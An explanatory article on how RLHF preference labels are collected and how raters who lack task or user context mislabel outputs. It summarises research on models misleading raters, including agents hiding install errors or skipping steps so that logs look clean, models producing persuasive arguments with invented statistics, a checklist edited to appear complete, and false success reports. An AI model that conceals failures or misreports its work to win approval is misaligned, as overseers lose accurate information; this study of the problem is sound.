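# Shared context between human raters and AI models in preference feedback

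## What a preference label is, and what the rater may not know

Preference feedback is a way of training AI models on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. A person, called the rater, reads a request and a model's two answers to it, then picks the better answer. This choice is a preference label. Developers collect thousands of labels, train a second model to predict them, and use that second model to score the first model's answers during further training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has become a standard step in building chat assistants.

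Developers rely on preference labels because nobody has found a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives another reason, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is true when the rater has the information needed to judge. A rater probably has it when comparing two explanations of photosynthesis, but may not when comparing two edits of a document from someone else's files, meant for readers the rater has never heard of. Raters who lack this information will usually still pick one of the edits.

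### From a choice to a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model built to follow instructions. Contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting model of the time, to imitate them. Raters then ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the trained GPT-3 answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted GPT-3 towards answers with higher scores.

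Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (V(A) − V(B)))

P is the probability that the rater picks output A. V(A) and V(B) are the values of the two outputs, meaning how good each one is. β measures how closely the rater's choices follow the difference in value. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability between 0 and 1. If V(A) = 2, V(B) = 1 and β = 1, then β times the difference in value is 1, and the rater picks A with probability sigmoid(1), or about 73%. With β = 3 the probability rises to about 95%, and with β = 0 it is 50%, whatever the values of the outputs.

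Ouyang and colleagues in effect set β to 1 and let the reward model's scores, r, stand in for the values. For each pair, training minimises −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). A reward model that scores the preferred answer one point higher incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair. If it scores the preferred answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores the other way. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. (The β in their paper is a different quantity, the weight of a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point.)

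The label used for training omits the rater's reason. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Their raters marked individual claims as supported or unsupported and rated each pair of answers on several scales. The team trained the reward model on only the final overall rating, and merged "much better" with "better". Predicting some of the other ratings too did not significantly improve the model. Lambert describes the same reduction in early work at Anthropic, where an eight-point scale became a binary signal. A label from a rater who misunderstood the task therefore looks the same as one from a rater who understood it. The label is also only relative, so a rater may prefer one answer when both are wrong.

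### Who the raters are

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, supplied the labels for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text, rank outputs and write answers to sensitive prompts. They looked for roughly 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers, but treated both as soft cut-offs. The contractors then went through onboarding, received written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

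The instructions asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who moved from one job to the other and missed the change would have produced wrong labels even with sound judgment.

The instructions also told raters to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters, who had not written the prompts, might have read a different intention into them. Early in the project they asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output.

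The raters gave the same label 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not gone through the screening did so 77.3% of the time. This agreement measures only consistency, so it can be high even when raters all make the same false guess about a user. Because of cost, the team used only one rater for most comparisons, so consistency could not be checked for those.

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where people argue about AI safety, disagreed about how much care goes into collecting preference labels. In the thread *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment* (outer alignment is the problem of training a system on the right goal), one commenter wrote that RLHF in practice means hiring workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and having them "think for like a few seconds" about the task. One of WebGPT's authors called this mostly wrong. WebGPT's contractors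 generally had an undergraduate degree or more, worked from a 17-page manual, passed a trial that the researchers checked by hand, and spent about ten minutes on each comparison, aided by citations from the model. This author estimated that going beyond quick labelling took around a third of the effort behind WebGPT, or two-thirds counting the citations.

The commenter withdrew the word "seconds" and conceded that the two orders of magnitude mattered. The commenter still held that the raters were lightly screened freelancers with a manual, a few minutes per item and little context.

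The raters in Nakano and colleagues' study seem to have judged answers by different criteria than the people asking the questions would have. The rating process was careful. The team hired 56 contractors, paid them by the hour so that they had no incentive to rush, and gave them a seven-step procedure for each comparison. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74%. They had a manual explaining what to look for and citations showing part of what the model had read, but neither described the person asking. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where, as Nakano and colleagues note, people want original, simplified explanations, and the team chose not to have raters judge answers on those qualities.

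### How teams collect labels in 2025 and 2026

Little is publicly known about current practice at the large developers. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic writes that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card does not give the number of workers who work on preferences, their qualifications or their instructions. Lambert, describing the trade from the buyer's side, writes that a developer signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees with the vendor on a long instruction document full of corner cases, and receives labels in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run six weeks and cost around $500,000. He also reports that nobody outside the companies knows how training for the latest models is divided between human labels and labels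 from other AI models.

Research groups publish more, and their papers suggest a shift in who does the rating. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had practising attorneys make 1,530 pairwise choices on 30 legal tasks and give 1,539 scores against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an output item by item. The researchers value the attorneys' time at about $48,500. The dataset is for evaluation and is not any developer's training data. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 people with a software background, recruited on Prolific, compared pairs of short Python solutions. They saw the problem, both solutions and a note on how the two differed.

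The material people rate has also changed. In 2021, WebGPT's raters spent an average of about ten minutes on each pair of paragraph-length answers and their references. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators chose between pairs of long research reports. The guidelines encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the researchers flagged and resampled any pair that took under three minutes. Each annotator considered four dimensions of quality with no fixed weights, because the researchers wanted to capture how people trade them off. The annotators also wrote short justifications, which the researchers used for auditing but not for training.

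Rubrics have become the other main source of human judgment for tasks where correctness can't be checked automatically. *Rubricon* (2026) uses several sets of criteria written by experts. One is HealthBench, a 2025 collection of health conversations with criteria from physicians, which it uses for both training and testing. *ARISE-RL* (2026) is about agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as search. Six specialists in travel planning and academic writing wrote its criteria. Their handbook gave them the background of each task and the behaviour the researchers intended, and some of their criteria covered which tools the agent should call.

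Expertise gives a rater some of the context needed to judge a response. An attorney knows what a sound indemnification clause looks like without being told, but she can't know from her training what this client has already conceded to the other side or which documents the model opened before it wrote the clause.

### Task context, user context and the standard

A rater can lack three kinds of background. Task context is what the model read and did while producing the output, including files, search results, tool logs and earlier turns of the conversation. User context is information about the person who asked, such as their purpose, expertise, circumstances and audience. The standard is the criteria the rater should use to judge the output.

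In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, a position paper on data labelling in general, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) observe that annotators rarely learn much about the setting of what they label, and they collect evidence that this matters. In one study of hate speech, annotators changed their judgments when told the author's probable race or dialect. In another experiment, annotators who judged whether outfits broke a dress code found fewer breaches than were implied by the answers of annotators who only reported whether the same outfits had the forbidden features. In a survey on Mechanical Turk, more than two-thirds of workers believed that knowing the purpose of a labelling task would help them with confusing ones.

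In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to "clean up the release notes for Friday". Release notes are the list of changes that a software team publishes with a new version. The assistant has read the team's code repository, which holds the program and its history, and an earlier chat in which the user mentioned that the readers are non-technical customers. The rater sees only the request and two drafts.

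Draft A has fourteen entries, sorted by software component, with ticket numbers, and it announces a new bulk export feature. Draft B has six entries in plain English and leaves bulk export out. The standard for this labelling job is whether the user could publish the draft on Friday without further work, and draft B is better by that standard. According to the repository, the team has finished bulk export but left it switched off in Friday's version, so customers who read about it in draft A wouldn't find it.

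Now remove one piece at a time, and leave the rater the other two.

- Without the task context, the rater does not know that bulk export is switched off. Draft B appears to have forgotten the biggest new feature, which is a worse fault than some jargon, and the rater picks A.
- Without the user context, the rater may well picture engineers as the readers. Engineers want every finished change, including those still switched off, and they want the ticket numbers. The rater picks A.
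- Without the standard, the rater may take "clean up" as a copy editor would: fix the wording and keep the content. Draft B threw out more than half of the entries. The rater picks A.

The categories sometimes overlap. The earlier chat is task context because the assistant read it, but it also contains the fact about the customers, which is user context, so showing the rater the chat would supply both. Often the user has never written such a fact down, and then showing the rater everything the model saw would not supply it.

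The user could make such a short request because she and the assistant had common ground, which is what two parties both know and know that they both know. She told the assistant about the customers and expects it to have access to that chat, so she need not repeat the information. If the assistant had instead learned about the customers from a file that she did not know it had opened, both would have known about them, but she would not have known that the assistant did, and so would have had no reason to rely on it. With the rater, she shares the English language and a general idea of what release notes are.

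Under the choice model, more careful raters would not repair the label. Suppose draft B is worth one point more than draft A given all the facts, but A looks one point better to a rater without the repository. With β = 1, informed raters pick B 73% of the time, and uninformed raters pick A equally often. If better pay and more time raise β to 3, both rates rise to 95%. Two uninformed raters working independently would then agree on about 91% of such pairs, well above the 73% agreement that the InstructGPT and WebGPT teams measured, but nearly all of the labels they agreed on would be wrong.

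## When the rater sees less than the model saw and did

In the release-notes example, a rater without the repository cannot know whether bulk export is live on Friday. The rater picks a draft anyway, so the label depends partly on a guess about bulk export. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled such guesses mathematically and worked out what RLHF does with labels that depend on them. They call the rater's situation partial observability, because the rater sees only part of what determines an output's value.

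### From events to a label

Their account starts with s, the full sequence of events while an AI system works on a task, including the commands it runs, the files it opens and the errors it gets. The value of this sequence is V(s). The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file. In the simplest version, a fixed rule O turns events into observations, so o = O(s). Different sequences can produce the same log.

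From the log, the rater forms a belief about what happened. Write b(s | o) for the probability that the rater gives to sequence s after seeing o. The rater may be well informed, naive or paranoid; Lang and colleagues require only that the probabilities add up to 1. The rater then compares two logs by their expected values:

E[V | o] = sum over all s of b(s | o) × V(s)

P(o preferred to o′) = sigmoid(β × (E[V | o] − E[V | o′]))

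This is the usual choice rule, with the value the rater expects in place of the true value. Suppose draft A of the release notes is three points better than draft B if bulk export is live, and one point worse if it is switched off. A rater who thinks both cases are equally likely expects A to be one point better (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1) and picks it more often than not, even when export is switched off and B is the better draft.

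Lang and colleagues assume that raters compute averages over every possible history, though they admit that real people do not. They regard this assumption as generous to the rater and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those they derive.

### Why training rewards appearance

Ordinary RLHF takes no account of the belief. The reward model learns from the choices as if the rater had seen s itself. But two sequences that leave the same log win equally often against any rival, so the reward model learns to score them the same, even if one is a sensible decision to stop and the other a concealed failure. With enough comparisons, the win rates fix the difference in expected value between any two logs. The reward model therefore ends up with

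V_obs(s) = E[V | O(s)]

plus a constant that makes no difference. V_obs(s) is how good the events look to someone who has only the log.

Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy (the AI system's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average score. J is a policy's true average value, and J_obs is its average apparent value. Developers want a high J, but training maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues argue that this is also true of direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on preference labels without a separate reward model.

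J_obs equals J in one special case, where the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences. The rater's expectations would then be right on average, even if they saw no log. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training keeps changing the policy, so the rater would need to know how a policy that does not exist yet will behave.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

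A policy can raise its apparent value without raising its true value, either by making bad work look better than it is or by spending effort to keep good work from looking worse than it is.

To define these precisely, Lang and colleagues measure the rater's errors in each direction. The overestimation error of a sequence is V_obs(s) − V(s) when this is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is V(s) − V_obs(s) when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Averaging over what a policy does gives the policy's own errors, E⁺ and E⁻. The definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, which here is the best policy by true value:

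- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ is higher than the reference policy's and its J_obs is higher too. The rater overestimates the work more, and the policy scores better.
- A policy shows overjustification if its E⁻ is lower than the reference policy's and its J is lower too. The rater underestimates the work less, but the work is worse.

Neither definition includes intention. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception that requires only systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

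Overjustification takes time away from other work, even though it is usually good for an AI system to keep people informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor explaining last week's work, when 15 minutes would do. The advisor learns more about that work, but they have no time left to plan next steps.

They prove that training on partial observations produces at least one of the two faults under two conditions. First, observations must be deterministic, meaning that the same events always produce the same log. Second, the reference policy must be optimal under J but not under J_obs, while the policy that training selects must be optimal under J_obs but not under J.

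The result follows from the identity J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for any policy because overestimates raise the apparent value above the true one and underestimates lower it. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the reference policy, so its gap J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

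The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which could be tiny. It also describes the end point of training with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which no real system reaches.

### An agent that can hide its errors

In the main worked example, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on a graphics card. The rater reads only the log. The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can add a few characters to the install command to discard any error message. If it hides a failure this way, it loses a further r points because the rater dislikes concealment.

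If a log confirms the drivers but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, which scores 1 point, or CUDA may have failed and the agent hidden the error, which scores −4 − r. The rater's suspicion, q, is the probability they assign to the hidden failure. The rater therefore expects this log to be worth 1 − q × (5 + r) points. When the log shows the failure, the rater knows it is worth −4.

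Once the agent has tried and failed, hiding the error gets the agent a better rating if the rater values the silent log above −4, which happens when q is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that silence conceals a failure still rewards concealment. The rater prefers the silent log to an open failure because the silent log might not conceal one. The threshold is lower for raters who dislike concealment more, falling to 20% at r = 20.

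The following averages are for r = 1 and a CUDA installation that succeeds half the time.

| After the drivers, the agent... | True average value | Apparent value, suspicion 50% | Apparent value, suspicion 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training selects the agent that hides its errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates that agent's work by 1.5 points on average but does not overestimate the work of the agent that logs its errors. At 90% suspicion, training correctly selects the agent that logs its errors.

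High suspicion does not always help, though. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten. Attempting it then has a true average value of −2.5 with errors logged and −3.4 with errors hidden, so the agent should stop after the drivers and take its 1 point. But a rater with 90% suspicion values stopping at −4.4, because it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. Training therefore selects the agent that attempts the installation and logs the likely failure. This is overjustification, because the attempt is useful only as proof that the agent is not hiding anything. At 50% suspicion, training instead selects the agent that hides errors. Lang and colleagues show that no level of suspicion leads training to the right policy here if the installation's chance of success is above zero but below one in three. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because the log is the same if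 the installation fails and shows a success if it works.

### An agent that can prove too much

In a second example, a lack of log output means the opposite of what it did in the first. The agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, NumPy's installer logs only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to the log. The agent can request a detailed log that also records success, but this subtracts r points because the rater would rather not read through it. Success is worth 5 points and failure −1.

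A log that stops after Python could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent skipped it. What matters now is the rater's trust, the probability they give to the quiet success. With r = 1 and a 50% chance of success, the NumPy step alone has these values:

| The agent... | True average value | Apparent value, trust 10% | Apparent value, trust 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
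| installs it quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| installs it with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a distrustful rater, training selects the agent that writes a detailed log. This agent gives up half a point of true value to prove that it did the work, which is overjustification. Once trust passes 30%, training instead selects the agent that skips installing NumPy and is credited with installing it. Training doesn't select the best policy, a quiet installation, at any level of trust, because skipping leaves the same log as a quiet success and avoids the risk of a visible failure.

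Skipping NumPy meets both definitions. The rater overestimates the work, and the underestimation error falls from 0.25 to zero because the agent no longer does any work that the rater could undervalue. The term "overjustification" fits this case poorly, since the agent hasn't justified anything, but the formal definition covers more than the example of the student with the overlong progress report.

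Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices for many combinations of penalty and belief. In the CUDA example the learned action switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example it did so in all but four settings.

### What remains unknown when the developer knows the rater's belief

Part of the problem is the false assumption in training that the rater saw everything. A developer who knew the rater's beliefs b could drop this assumption and ask which values V would lead a rater with those beliefs to make these choices, but several candidates for V may fit the choices equally well.

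In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Both versions are worth 11 points, including the drivers. The rater's choices depend only on the average of the two values, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each version is. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, values of 31 for success with errors suppressed and −9 for success without would produce the same labels as 11 and 11. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not show which pair of values is right. A reward model that learned 31 and −9 would teach the agent to suppress errors, even though the developer had described the rater's belief correctly.

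Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean what the labels leave undetermined. It can be described using a matrix B of the beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of events. Multiplying B by V gives the expected value of every observation, and the labels depend only on these expected values and β. A change V′ to the values does not affect the labels if B × V′ = 0, meaning that it averages out to zero for every observation. The set of such changes is the kernel of B, or ker B.

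There is one more restriction. The value of a sequence is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through (possibly with later states counting for less), so some changes to V are impossible. Let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards for states into values for sequences. The possible value functions are then the image of Γ, or im Γ. The result is:

Ṽ fits all the labels if and only if Ṽ = V + V′ + c, with V′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

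Here c is a constant, and ker B ∩ im Γ is the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the labels determine the values up to the constant c, and therefore the best policy.

This is the case in the NumPy example, even though the log is silent. The rater can recognise a failed NumPy installation with Python and one without, and the difference in their values is the value of having Python. Adding that to the value of doing nothing gives the value of installing Python and stopping. That result and the average value of the silent log, which the labels also provide, determine the value of a quiet success.

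Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four settings, two from each example, where ordinary training had produced a wrong policy. Training that used the simulated rater's true beliefs found the best policy in three of them. Two were the NumPy settings, which have no ambiguity. The third was the CUDA setting with a 10% chance of success, where ambiguity remains, and Lang and colleagues attribute that result to luck. In the other CUDA setting, with 50% suspicion and a 50% chance of success, the agent kept hiding errors. The experiment supports the theory in a world with few possible histories, a simulated rater and known beliefs.

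A developer would never know raters' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B produces only a correspondingly small error in the inferred values. But they also give an example with ambiguity in which some values that fit the labels lead to a worse policy than ordinary training does, so knowing what raters believe doesn't guarantee an improvement.

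### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces probabilities over sequences of events with beliefs about how strongly the work has certain features, such as accuracy or readability. This is closer to how people think, because no rater holds a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced a long log. In this theory, the work's true value is the sum of its features' true strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater cares about that feature. The rater's feedback is the same sum, but uses the strengths the rater believes the features have.

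Lang and Forré describe an early robotics experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some praised the hand when it had only moved in front of the ball and appeared to be holding it. A developer who knew that these raters believed the hand had grasped the ball could treat their praise as feedback for grasping, rather than for hovering in front of the camera.

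For example, release notes might have two features, accuracy and readability, each between 0 and 1. A rater gives 4 points to a draft they believe is accurate but unreadable, and 6 to one they believe is both accurate and readable. Accuracy must be worth 4 points to this rater, and readability 2. If the second draft is actually readable but inaccurate, the developer can correct its score from 6 to 2.

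In this example, the developer could work out how much the rater values accuracy even though the rater never saw a draft they believed to be inaccurate. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result. The corresponding ambiguity in their setting disappears whenever the true combinations of features can be produced by adding and subtracting multiples of the rater's beliefs about the features across all observations. The beliefs can be wrong, as long as they are varied enough and the developer knows them.

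The basic theory assumes that the developer knows which features the rater cares about, the true strength of each feature in every possible piece of work, and what the rater would believe after each possible observation. A developer who could measure the accuracy of every draft would have much less reason to ask a rater. The theory also assumes that value is a weighted sum of features and, in its main form, that raters report values as numbers. Preference labels give less information. In the example, a choice between the two drafts could at best reveal that the second is worth 2 points more, which gives the value of readability but leaves the value of accuracy unknown.

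Lang and Forré relax the first of these demands. A substitute for the rater's true belief model is sufficient if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if it has zero ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, hoping that human concepts are simple combinations of the concepts in those models. They call this proposal preliminary, and the paper includes no experiments on it.

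### Evidence from language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had human raters judge the output of language models before and after training, on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

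For the reading task, 35 raters hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage but didn't have time to read it properly. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgments.

The training did not use these raters' labels. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models, one built from earlier judgments of arguments about such passages and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot, raters wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

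In all three set-ups, raters approved of the trained model's outputs more often (by 6 to 14 percentage points), while correctness barely improved. Raters also made more mistakes:

| Training reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
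| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The raters' effort did not drop. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and included invented statistics that raters found persuasive, and its programs were harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests.

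As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often, so the original reward seemed to be the cause. Many later papers cited the study as a natural example of ordinary RLHF teaching a model to mislead.

### What a failed replication changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the study's code and found a different explanation for the reading results. The reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage it was about, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training rarely saw enough of the passage to answer the question, because the code cut the passage off after 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o,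 an OpenAI model, to compare the cut and full passages, it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the cut version. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model give its argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

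Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text accounts for all of the misleading behaviour in the simulation, but one of their own runs fits this poorly. When they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. That pattern should have returned if missing text were the whole cause, so the change of model or of answer format must matter too, and they did not test the two separately. Their criterion, that reward rises while accuracy falls, is also stricter than that of Wen and colleagues, who looked for approval that rises without a matching gain in correctness. Flat accuracy is compatible with the original criterion. Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the part with human raters, so it is unknown how people would have judged the repaired model's arguments.

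Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* (2025). They said they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text, and that training software commonly cuts off inputs. Their critics answered that the paper mentioned neither choice, and that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had other help in checking an argument.

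The critics are right that the reading results are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the reward model the text. But the results are still relevant to raters who lack task context, because a reward model without the passage is in the same position as a rater who cannot see what the AI system read. Trained with that reward model, the AI system learned to argue more persuasively but no more accurately. The experiment is still not a clean test of Lang and colleagues' theory, in which the AI system sees everything and the rater sees only part. The AI system in the experiment could seldom have found the right answer, so there was little honest work for persuasion to replace.

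The programming results have held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have pushed the model towards dense code that people struggle to read, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has happened in deployed products that learned from their users' feedback.

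### Agents whose logs nobody reads in full

The programming raters could see the entire program, but they relied on a few tests because the code was hard to follow in ten minutes. In practice, then, the observation is what the rater takes in, and a complete log that nobody reads is little better than a missing one. Lang and colleagues intended their installation examples as small, simplified versions of systems whose logs run to thousands of lines. They also point to ChatGPT, whose users could give an answer a thumbs up or down without having seen the web pages behind it.

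There is less direct evidence for agents than for question answering and code. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a language model edited a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete. Wen and colleagues object that this experiment used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. None of the studies described here trained an agent on labels from people who had skimmed its logs, so the size of the effect in that setting is an open question.

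The theory may also understate the problem for agents that report on their own work. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater observes depends only on what happened, not directly on what the AI system chooses to tell the rater. This excludes, for example, a system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them the savings are growing. In the CUDA example, an agent with 50%-suspicious raters could make a hidden failure look 3 points better than it was by suppressing the log output. If the same raters read only a closing summary and believed it, the agent could write that the installation had succeeded and receive the full 11 points for work whose true value was negative.

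## When the rater does not know who asked, or why

A rater who has read every line of an agent's log can still lack the user context. "Is coffee good for you?" has one good answer for a healthy student and another for someone with high blood pressure, and the rater cannot tell from the question which of them asked. Such a request is underspecified, because its best answer depends on facts missing from it. The rater must still choose between two answers, so they have to imagine a user.

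Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, describe a rater who does not know the user's intention. Ideally, the rater judges an answer by its average value across the possible intentions, weighted by how likely each one is given the prompt. Lang and colleagues describe a rater who sees only a log in much the same way, with possible histories in place of possible intentions.

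Suppose one answer praises coffee and the other opens with a warning about blood pressure. The praise is one point better for users with normal blood pressure, and the warning is four points better for users with high blood pressure. A rater who thinks one in ten askers has high blood pressure expects the praise to be half a point better on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4). A rater who thinks three in ten do expects the warning to be half a point better. With β = 1, each rater picks the answer they expect to be better 62% of the time. Both understand the answers perfectly but disagree about who asks such questions, and neither guess appears in the label.

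### What changes when raters learn who asked

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, measured how common underspecified requests are and what raters do when they get the missing facts. They took 3,580 requests from five collections that researchers use to compare models, most of them from Chatbot Arena, and had GPT-4o sort the requests by type, allowing more than one type per request. GPT-4o labeled 76% as open-ended, meaning they allow many detailed answers, and 18% as incomplete, meaning they omit something essential ("What is the best team in the league?"). It labeled 19% as subjective and 2% as ambiguous. An open-ended request is not always a problem for a rater, so the researchers also asked three models whether a useful answer would need more context. All three answered yes for 1,881 requests, just over half.

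For these requests, models wrote follow-up questions that an assistant might ask and possible answers to each. The context for the coffee question might include "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". Each request had about nine follow-up questions on average, and GPT-4o picked one answer to each so that together they described a consistent user. People who checked a sample found about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic. However, no real user supplied the answers, and a person asking about coffee may not have nine requirements.

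Malaviya and colleagues then compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the usual setting, neither the models nor the raters had the context. In another, the models answered without it but the raters saw it. In the last, both had it. Three people judged each of 100 examples for every pair of models and every setting, which gives 2,700 ratings. Five autoraters judged the full set of requests. These are the results for GPT-4o against Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model, decided by majority vote:

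| Who had the context | Raters | GPT-4o won | Gemini-1.5-Flash won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Human | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Raters only | Human | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| Raters and models | Human | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| Nobody | Autoraters | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| Raters only | Autoraters | 54% | 46% | 0.3% |
| Raters and models | Autoraters | 68% | 32% | 0.2% |

Human raters switched from favoring Gemini to favoring GPT-4o only when the models had the context too. The models then wrote new answers, so the switch mostly reflects how well GPT-4o adapted to the user it was told about, and isn't evidence that raters had misjudged the old answers. When raters saw the context alongside the old answers, the overall result hardly changed, although individual verdicts may have changed in both directions and cancelled out. The samples are also small: the percentages correspond to a lead of 40 pairs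 to 33 for Gemini without context, which could easily be chance, and 48 to 30 for GPT-4o when both raters and models had it.

The autoraters reversed the order once they had the context, but their instructions changed at the same time. With context, they had to check each answer against every follow-up item and choose the answer that met more of them, so they had a new standard as well as information about the user.

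The comparison between Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B is better evidence that context changes people's verdicts on the same answers. Without context, human raters preferred Claude by 59% to 38%, with 4% ties. When only the raters had the context, Claude's lead shrank to 46% to 36%, and ties rose to 18%.

Agreement among human raters, measured as the share who gave the most common verdict, rose with context in all six comparisons, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Only one rise was statistically significant, from 66% to 75% for Claude against Llama when the models had the context too. Agreement was weak in every setting, since three raters choosing at random between two answers would score 75% on average, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie. Raters with context also had to fill in a checklist of which answer met which requirement before giving their verdict,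 and the checklist alone may have increased their agreement. The autoraters' gains were all significant, at 3 to 11 points.

Context also affected the reasons raters gave. Both people and autoraters wrote short justifications, which GPT-4o sorted into reasons about an answer's surface, such as style or length, and reasons about its content, such as relevance and correctness. With context, the share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

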